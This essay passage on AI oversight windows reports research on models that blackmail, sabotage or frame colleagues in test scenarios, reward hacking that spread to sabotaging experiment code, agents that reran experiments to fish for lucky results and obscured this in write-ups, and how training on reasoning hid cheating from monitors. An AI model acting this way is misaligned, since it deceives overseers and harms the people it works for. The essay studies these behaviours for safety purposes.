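The step from language to agency has so far been fast but not sudden. Time horizons have grown roughly 600-fold since GPT-4, but this took more than three and a half years. Many weak agents appeared during that time, and people learned from the agents' mistakes.

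Cybersecurity looks more like an overhang. By the time agents could carry out most of an intrusion, in autumn 2025, their underlying models had already been trained on most of what is publicly known about hacking. Defenders never had a period when agents could act for hours but lacked security knowledge. The wholesaler's assistant would likewise have learned accounting rules, contract law and how auditors look for fraud before its first day with access to the accounts.

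### Does good behaviour in chat carry over to action?

All three arguments for optimism would be stronger if a model that behaves well in conversation also behaved well as an agent. Researchers tested this directly in 2026.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools in six fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. They then asked the models for things they were forbidden to provide, such as confidential patient records, often using tricks meant to get around their safety training. All six models sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. Even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised, this happened 219 times in about 4,500 improper requests, or roughly 5%.

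Cartagena and Teixeira's method partly explains how a model could do both, because they scored the refusal from the model's last message, after it had finished using the tools. A model could therefore fetch the records and then decline to discuss them. That refusal would have prevented the harm in a chat, but it comes too late when an agent has already opened the records.

The share of runs without a forbidden call differed between the best and worst wording of the instructions by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected. A separate program that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, but the models attempted such calls as often as they did without it.

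Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the carry-over more precisely. They wrote 384 sets of matched harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. For each set, they gave a model the same request in an ordinary chat, with tools available, and with tools plus added pressure to comply. They counted how often a model that had refused in chat made an unsafe tool call when it had tools.

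The last column below follows from their overall rates and covers the harmful requests that the model had not refused in chat. Both columns of unsafe calls are for the version without added pressure.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests it refused in chat | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
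| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model made fewer unsafe calls on the requests it had refused in chat, so some caution seems to carry over. But the effect is small for Qwen, and even for Llama a refusal in chat only halves the rate of unsafe calls. Some of the difference may also be because the most blatant requests are easy to recognise in either setting.

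Command R seems to have been safer mainly because it rarely used its tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Gupta and colleagues also searched the models' internal activity for a pattern associated with refusing. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

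These were small or older models, and the requests with tools named the tools explicitly, so the wording differed slightly from the chat version. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) uses identical prompts with and without tools, and it also reports that models which followed the rules in text broke them once they had tools.

Almost all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but Kutasov and colleagues think it is probably why Claude fell back in the blackmail test on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

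They then compared several remedies, using scenarios that gave the model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

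A quite different dataset did equally well with a 28th as much text. It consisted of conversations in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas. Claude took no actions and used no tools in these conversations, but what it learned from them carried over to tests in which it had to act.

This is the best evidence that having language first helped, and the kind of concrete use that Yudkowsky's colleague had asked for. Anthropic had described the character it wanted in an English document, which it calls Claude's constitution. Claude drafted the dilemmas, then rewrote its answers to fit the document better. The model trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of runs, compared with 19% without the rewriting. An agent that didn't understand language could not have read the constitution or used it to improve its own training data.

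The Jerusalem Post reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail tests. Some of these scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour than others, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the tests. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so even Opus 4.5's score may somewhat overstate how well it behaves.

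The remedy may not work when reward has taught a model to misbehave. In another Anthropic experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on some of the company's real programming exercises. According to their summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the model learned to cheat, and then also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage the experiment's own code. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent. More varied safety training worked, and so did preventing the cheating.

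Other researchers have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at Britain's AI Security Institute, reproduced the experiment and found some of the same wider misbehaviour. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model trained only by reward also learned to cheat, but it did not become more malicious in general. Part of the difference may be that MacDiarmid's team gave their model information about cheating beforehand.

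Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Conversations about business ethics might prevent the wholesaler's assistant from blackmailing the director, but they might not stop it from paying suppliers late if doing so had earned it rewards.

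## How much time the order gives for oversight

Researchers found blackmail and cheating in models that were mostly too weak to do much damage. An oversight window is the period in which a system is capable enough for researchers to learn from studying it but not yet able to do a given serious harm. It opens when the system gains an ability that makes its faults visible, and closes when it gains the last capability the harm requires.

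The time available for oversight of sabotage by a company's own AI agents began when models could pursue a goal through a fictional company's email, because researchers could then observe some of them choosing blackmail. It will end when an agent can keep a hidden project going for weeks inside a real company without anyone noticing.

### Estimating the length of a window

For harms that depend mainly on long autonomous work, METR's time horizons give a rough estimate:

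window length = log₂(dangerous horizon / present horizon) × doubling time

METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more in May 2026. If a harm requires an agent that can complete a month-long project (167 working hours) half the time, the horizon has to grow from 16 hours by a factor of 10.4, or about 3.4 doublings. That would take about 12 months at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, and about 24 months at the older pace of one every seven months.

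| Present horizon | Dangerous horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | One working month (167 hours) | 12 months | 24 months |
| 40 hours | One working month | 7 months | 14 months |
| 40 hours | One working year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 40 months |

The one-month threshold is only an example, since nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to cause serious harm. The estimate depends less on this threshold than on the doubling time. At the faster pace, raising the threshold from a month to a year adds only about 13 months, whereas an error in the doubling time changes the whole estimate in proportion.

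Cyberattacks offer a rough check on the formula. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes in March 2023, and the best agents had reached about two hours by the autumn of 2025, when one carried out most of an espionage campaign. With a seven-month doubling time, the formula gives a window of 34 months, while the actual window was about 30 months. However, nobody could have known in 2023 that two hours was the relevant horizon.

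### What the estimate leaves out

The formula assumes that an agent must succeed half the time to cause harm, but many attackers could use one that succeeds far less often. If Mythos Preview's success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, it can already complete about one in eight month-long tasks. A system trying to hide from its developer might need a much higher rate, because one failure could expose it. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about nine months at the faster pace.

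The horizon estimates are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler calculated that they could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the estimated date of reaching a dangerous level by about four months in either direction. This error cancels out if the dangerous level comes from the same measurements, but not if it comes from elsewhere, such as the time a professional team needs for a real intrusion. Some harms also require concealment or physical skill, so a long horizon may not be enough to cause them.

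The pace of progress may also change before the window closes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its general index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration began around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

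AI's own work on AI research could shorten the window further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the increase. If the doubling time fell by half again, to 1.8 months, the 12-month window would shrink to six months.

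Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether better AI researchers would keep speeding up progress if the supply of computers stayed fixed. He thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any speed-up. The shortage could still slow progress later, and he considers a runaway acceleration far from inevitable.

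### What the time made possible

When AI was used mostly for conversation, people reviewed nearly everything it did. Early coding agents still allowed some review, as users could watch the steps and interrupt. But review takes longer as tasks grow. If an agent takes 1,000 steps on a week-long task and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checking takes just over eight hours, so five such agents would fill the reviewer's week. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents' computation a day. One person could probably read only a small part of that output.

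The interval also gave outsiders time to learn how to test models before release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 in which an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning. The system found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about anything that might have made the results misleading. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved.

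For biological weapons, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a more realistic kind of test than written questions. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without, and evaluators compare how often each group succeeds. The paper also describes how companies link such tests to decisions by naming a dangerous capability in advance and deciding what they will do if a model turns out to have it.

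These threshold commitments suit an oversight window because a company can write the rule before any model has the capability and before it has a product it could lose by following the rule. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments of this general kind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain that in a good commitment, if a measure of risk reaches a stated level, the safeguards must reach a stated level too. If they can't, the company pauses development or release.

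The 12 published policies fell well short of this. The researchers scored each one against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the gap was not due to unsolved technical problems.

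Most companies left themselves discretion over the steps that would hurt them most. They used phrases like "may consider" about pausing development, and often didn't make clear who would decide. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, others could lower theirs. The companies' plans for loss of control mostly listed research they still had to do.

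Some of these promises now have legal force. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish such a policy, including for models they use only internally, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the policy. But Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation, and it is hard to show that a developer has broken a vague promise.

### Reading a model's reasoning

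Written reasoning that people can read is perhaps the most valuable thing the order provided. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why it is informative. A language model produces each token by passing information up through a fixed number of layers. To use a result from the top layers in further work at the bottom, it has to write a token and read it back. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, which acts as working memory.

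Suppose a wholesaler's AI assistant plans to pay suppliers late. It has to find the invoices that are due, work out which suppliers will complain, and choose the payment dates. If it can't do all this without writing out some of its reasoning, part of the plan will appear there, and a second program can flag it before any payment is late.

Models also tend to reason openly when they don't need to. In several experiments, models wrote things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw. Training usually rewards only the final result, so it puts little direct pressure on the reasoning to look acceptable. But it does reward answers that look helpful and harmless, which makes them a poorer guide than the reasoning to what a model is doing.

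The important part of the reasoning may still be hidden. A model could write an innocent-looking plan and do the incriminating reasoning inside its layers. Some harmful acts also need hardly any reasoning, especially once people routinely trust agents with important decisions. For example, an agent trusted to approve invoices could approve a fraudulent one in a single step.

Korbak and colleagues describe four ways in which developers could lose readable reasoning:

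- More reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from ordinary English, because only the result earns a reward.
- Developers could train the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, and it would then reflect the model's decisions less faithfully.
- Rewarding answers that look good could change the reasoning indirectly, since the same weights produce both.
- New designs could let models do long reasoning in internal numbers and write none of it down.

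Google accidentally trained a model's written reasoning in a small run that contributed to no released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the reasoning. The safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

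Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number rose by 26%, as the signs of cheating did. It would have mentioned 89 of the 100 shortcuts at the start and 80 of the 126 at the end, so the number it left out would have risen from 11 to 46. The cheating would have got worse, but someone who only read the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement, and someone who only counted suspicious words would have seen a large one.

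In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused the change in the other run. Google cites this case in explaining why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Better models weaken this form of oversight even if developers don't alter the written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can already do some fairly long tasks without writing any reasoning, so models may be able to carry out a growing number of harmful acts the same way. Models may also learn to control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, but the test that showed it did not exist when Google released the model.

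Developers may be able to recover some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that a dedicated training objective made models' reasoning more useful to monitors, even in models whose reasoning had already become less informative. It is still unknown whether the gains last through further training or hold up when a model tries to evade the monitor.

### How windows close

Evaluators are running out of tasks that the best models can't do. Companies justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its abilities, and therefore its risks, stay below some upper bound. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that evaluators have some idea of a model's limits if it fails the hardest tasks in a test, but no upper bound if it passes them all. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, had already warned that capability evaluations were not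 on track to fill the role that threshold commitments give them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted, notes that leading tests often become too easy within two years. At the current pace, horizons grow about 100-fold in that time. To last two years, a new test for agents with a 40-hour horizon would therefore need tasks that take a person about two working years.

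Even month-long tasks take a lot of work to prepare. At METR's usual four human attempts per task, 20 tasks of 167 hours each would take more than 13,000 hours, or nearly seven years of one person's work, and agents' horizons would grow by about a fifth every month while that work went on. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update refers to the same difficulty.

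Testing models on problems that nobody has solved avoids starting with a test that is too easy. But success on an open problem in mathematics is weak evidence of whether an agent can hide a project from its employer.

Outsiders also depend on what companies let them publish. Anthropic gave METR a great deal of access for the October assessment, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

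People inside the companies are steering less of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of Google's code changes in October still needed a person to steer or contribute. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The figures measure different things. Anthropic's covers work that people still supervised, and it relies on ratings by the company's own models.

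The speed of the change at Anthropic matters more than the exact share. Sarma and colleagues suggested two events that should make planners take short timelines more seriously: an AI system becoming able to complete software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Neither had happened by the autumn of 2026, but both were probably close. An annual review could easily miss when either happened.

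Google's account has shifted too. In October, its safety report found no significant overall acceleration of AI research. On November 29, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He gave no measurement, so it is unclear whether the pace of research changed or only Google's description of it.

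### A yardstick from the age of text

Some measures of AI capability worked well when progress meant better language but work less well for agents. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that the suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

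Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, the same loss used in pretraining. A better model has a lower perplexity. The partly trained model that was given "She put the kettle on" had an average loss of 2.46, which gives a perplexity of about 12. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

The measure has advantages for an agreement between competitors: it is cheap, changes smoothly as models improve, and doesn't require anyone to write month-long tasks. In 2020, when most progress came from pretraining, it would have tracked capability fairly well.

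Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's own perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. DeepSeek's experiment shows how this can happen, since rewarding correct answers made its model far better at mathematics, but nothing in that reward would make it better at predicting a newspaper article.

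Kaplan also argued that perplexity is easy to game and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and keep training it as an agent. This objection is serious because heavier reinforcement learning could make models' written reasoning unreadable. The limit might slow the training that taught models to use language, speed up the training that teaches them to act, and leave people with less insight into the resulting models.

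### Unused time and slow adoption

A window for oversight helps only if companies and governments use it. Google did not publish its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro until weeks after releasing the model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan) quotes a governance expert who called the report "meager" and "worrisome". Some companies have also weakened their threshold commitments without clearly explaining why.

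The objection is right that the length of a window only sets an upper limit on how much people can prepare, but length still matters a great deal because preparation takes a fairly fixed amount of time. Suppose researchers need six months to build a safeguard and companies need three more to adopt it. A 24-month window then leaves 15 months to discover the problem and a 12-month window leaves three, so halving the window cuts the time for discovery by four fifths. People did use some of the time they had. For example, Anthropic traced and largely removed the tendency to blackmail while it had appeared only in scenarios about invented companies.

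A more hopeful objection is that people adopt new capabilities slowly, so there may be more time for oversight than the trend in horizons suggests. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of jobs. Users of Anthropic's programming agent also seem cautious. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, but even the 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted turns was only about 42 minutes, and the median was much shorter, according to company findings quoted by Ftrain.

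As Anthropic cautions, those two figures are closer than they look, because the horizon is measured in human working time. An agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would finish a task at the horizon in about 42 minutes. So a few users may already have been giving Claude the longest tasks it could handle. Most were not, which suggests that ordinary use lags well behind capability.

This delay helps most with harms that require wide use, such as the loss of many jobs at once. It helps much less with misuse, since attackers began using ARTEX within weeks of its release. It gives almost no protection against accidents inside AI companies, which use their own models first. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

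## Attempts to change the order in favour of safety

People who want more time for oversight have looked for ways to change the order in which AI capabilities arrive. One approach is differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues set out the idea in 2022 as a principle for research policy. They asked funders to consider how technologies affect one another, because one technology can make another safer, defend against it or replace it. For example, better containment could make research on a dangerous virus safer, a vaccine could protect people from the virus, and a method that needs no live virus could replace work with the live one. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version he called "d/acc", for defensive acceleration. He wanted developers to press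 ahead with technologies that favour defenders, such as better cybersecurity and protection against airborne disease.

How long defenders are exposed depends on the gap between the date a threat arrives and the date the defence against it arrives. Suppose a tool that finds security flaws will arrive in 12 months and a tool that repairs them in 18, which leaves defenders exposed for six months. A project that brings the repair tool forward by six months removes the exposure, provided the flaw-finder's date doesn't change. If the same research also brings the flaw-finder forward by four months, defenders are still exposed for four months. If it brings the flaw-finder forward by eight, they are exposed for eight months and would have been better off without the project.

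### Three possible orders

*Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the order of AI's effects should guide priorities at least as much as the date of human-level AI. Early changes affect who has power and what tools people have when later ones arrive. Forethought describes three hypothetical paths.

On the path called a silent intelligence explosion, AI has little effect on the world until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very quickly. The world then faces superintelligence with roughly today's institutions. The most useful work now would be preparing to automate safety research, and perhaps preparing an agreement to slow down at the critical time. Most other problems could wait, because a safe superintelligence could help with them.

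A fast-growing economy would first give people practice managing agents, by trial and error, as the agents took on larger tasks across many industries. Many people would also lose their jobs, and AI would become a major political issue. Plans that need strong public support would then be more realistic, but governments might struggle to keep up with companies. Forethought suggests working now on legal and technical rules for agents, and on ways to keep power from concentrating.

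If better collective reasoning comes first, people will use AI to help them find information, make forecasts and reach agreements. Ambitious international agreements could become feasible, so it would make sense to lay the groundwork for them. It would also be important to measure which AI advisers deserve trust, because people in the flattery experiments preferred the chatbot that told them they were right.

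Events in 2026 don't fit any one path neatly. METR estimates that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, while most of the economy has changed much less, which looks like the start of a silent explosion. But the estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Hundreds of millions of people also use AI every week, so "silent" hardly describes it.

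Forethought doesn't think people should plan mainly for the silent path, partly because technology rarely advances in large jumps. That argument still holds, since a doubling of the pace is not a large jump, but it is now harder to assume that the wider economy will change first. Forethought also considers the silent path unusually dangerous and suggests avoiding it by speeding up other uses of AI, such as tools that help people coordinate. A better forecasting tool would help only if it arrived early enough and the people in charge acted on its forecasts, because the tool itself doesn't slow an automated AI researcher.

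### Which research will AI speed up first?

The order in which AI automates different kinds of research may be the one that matters most for safety. *AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) uses the term "safety tax" for how much people have to invest in safety to stay safe as a technology advances. AI is unusual because it can do the research itself. The tax rises if AI automates capabilities research before safety research, and falls if safety research is automated first.

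He expects the tax to peak when systems are slightly or moderately more capable than people. Weaker systems would struggle to cause an existential catastrophe, and by the time much stronger ones exist, researchers should have worked out most of the theory. In between, AI might be superhuman at some kinds of research and mediocre at others.

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Wehner tried to forecast the order, but not the dates, in which AI would make ten fields progress ten times as fast as today. If capabilities research reaches that speed in 2030, for example, and safety research in 2032, AI could make decades' worth of progress while alignment lags behind. With the dates reversed, researchers might solve the main safety problems before they urgently need the solutions.

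Five of his fields are safety research: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment theory, scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check), AI control (preventing harm even if a model is misaligned) and tests for dangerous capabilities. The other five are pretraining algorithms, post-training methods, data generation, agent scaffolding and efficiency.

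He scored each field from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means AI should speed up the field more easily. The scores combine his own judgement with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, in a ratio of five to three. The factor averages below are based on his scores.

| Factor | What earns a high score | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
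| Creativity | More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Data | Many papers and much open code | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Feedback | Clear signs of success or failure | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Computing power | Labour is scarcer than computers | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Scheming | A misaligned AI has little reason to sabotage the work | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Incentive | Companies want the results | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
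| **Weighted average** | | | **5.21** | **6.45** |

For interpretability, the calculation is:

(7.62 × 1.0 + 4.56 × 1.5 + 4.88 × 0.2 + 3.88 × 2.5 + 7.88 × 2.5 + 2.00 × 0.4 + 3.88 × 0.5) / 8.6 = 5.53

The weights add up to 8.6. Computing power accounts for about 41% of that total, so interpretability scores as well as it does largely because the field is short of people more than computing power.

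Agent scaffolding scores highest overall, at 7.35, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.04. Pretraining algorithms are the only capabilities field that scores poorly, at 5.37, because testing new algorithms takes so much computing power.

Changing the weights shows how far the result depends on them.

| Change to the model | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.21 | 6.45 |
| Give every factor the same weight | 4.34 | 7.02 |
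| Drop scheming | 5.40 | 6.34 |
| Double the weight on computing power | 5.85 | 6.00 |
| Drop feedback | 5.94 | 6.02 |
| Drop feedback and scheming | 6.27 | 5.83 |

Capabilities research stays ahead in most versions, but its lead nearly disappears without the feedback factor, which Wehner says convinces him most. His forecast therefore depends mainly on the claim that it is much easier for researchers to tell whether a model has become more capable than whether it has become safer. One reason to believe this, given in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), is that a model may hide its misbehaviour and make a failed safety method look successful.

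The model is also structurally weak because its weighted average lets a high score on one factor offset a low score on another. Alignment theory gets a perfect 10 for computing power, since theorists barely need computers, but only 1.38 for feedback. Extra labour helps little in a field where nobody can tell good work from bad, so alignment theory's score may be too high even though it ranks last. A lead of 1.24 points also can't be converted into a number of months.

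### Will longer tasks hold capabilities research back?

A commenter on Wehner's post argued that he had underrated an obstacle to capabilities research. To learn whether a change has improved an agent, researchers have to test it on tasks it finds difficult. Once agents easily finish anything that takes hours and fail only at projects of several months, every test becomes slow and expensive, but many areas of safety research could still use short tasks.

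The commenter later reclassified this as a feedback problem and exempted two fields, because efficiency researchers only have to show that the same model can run on fewer resources, and pretraining researchers can use perplexity. That leaves post-training, data generation and scaffolding. If all three had feedback as poor as the average safety field's, the capabilities average would fall from 6.45 to 5.83, which would halve its lead over the safety average.

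METR's difficulty in finding tasks long enough for the latest agents suggests that the obstacle is real, but safety researchers face it too. The most direct test of whether an AI would seize power is to let it become powerful enough and watch, which nobody can responsibly do. The commenter points out that safety researchers have always had to use shorter substitutes. These are quick to run, but it is hard to know how well they predict what an AI would do if it could seize power.

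Another commenter, Ben West, suggested the usefulness of large amounts of mediocre work as an eighth factor. A hundred mediocre ideas for pretraining are probably worthless, but a hundred examples of an AI hiding a flaw in code can help researchers build monitors, even if most would fool only an amateur. Wehner agreed that this favours AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities, but didn't think it changed his conclusion.

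### What agents achieved in 2026

Experiments with AI agents that do research allow a rough check on the model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

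The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults during the project, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

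The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when the researchers ran it on one of the questions using OpenAI's own agent software.

In October Epoch AI published a test with a more objective score (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on graphics chips to invent a better post-training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable's method brought no improvement.

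Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups obscured this. According to Fable's notes, it did so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company that used such agents would have to check every result. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also fell short, even though they had probably seen the human paper in training.

AI agents did much better than human researchers on one safety problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, much as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The score is the fraction of the gap a method closes between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers. If those are 60% and 80%, a method that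 gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5. Two researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

These results are the opposite of what Wehner's scores suggest. Post-training gets 7.38 for feedback and 6.21 overall, yet Epoch AI's agents failed at it. Scalable oversight, which covers the problem Wen and colleagues chose, gets only 3.88 and 4.76. The difference probably has more to do with the tests than with the fields. Epoch AI's agents had to match a published invention, while Wen's had to beat a week of tuning. Wen and colleagues had also turned their problem into one with a clear score, which most safety research lacks. When they tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

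AI agents show the same mixture of strength and weakness on capabilities work with a clear score. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 beat the best known time for training a small image-recognition network. Prime Intellect had agents speed up the training of a small language model, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

Agents in 2026 could therefore improve a metric in either safety or capabilities research, but capabilities research has more metrics to improve. Many small improvements can add up to METR's doubling at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' labour would have to speed up to produce this doubling. Part of AI progress comes from using more computers, so algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall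 pace. If labour and computing power for experiments are equally important in finding algorithms, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

The same arithmetic is encouraging for safety. Under Cotra's assumption, ten times as much labour produces only about 3.2 (√10) times as much progress in algorithms, because experiments still need computers. In a safety field that needs few computers, the gain could be much closer to tenfold. But AI would have to speed up the whole job, including judging which results are right, which the agents in both the Kirgis and Epoch AI tests failed to do. METR has published no comparable estimate for safety research, so nobody outside the companies can say which kind of research is ahead.

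### Four ways to favour safety

If Wehner is right, better feedback would change the order most. He suggests running simulated contests between saboteurs and monitors, and building models with known faults so that researchers can count how often a method finds them. In his model, raising every safety field's feedback score by two points lifts the safety average to 5.79 and closes almost half of the gap.

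This assumes that the new scores measure safety, which is hard to guarantee. On a mathematics dataset, Wen's agents found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct and stopped using the weak model's judgements. A good score can also help capabilities, since a program that grades safety work can often provide rewards for training. Solving Wen's problem, how to train a strong model with weak supervision, would also mean that a company needs fewer expensive human experts.

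Companies could also give safety researchers early access to new models. Wehner gives the example of a rule that a new model be used only for safety work in its first month. A month is a modest head start, and it helps only if the model is already useful for safety research. The researchers would also be relying on the model when people know least about how trustworthy it is. Whatever they learn about using it well would also help the capabilities teams a month later.

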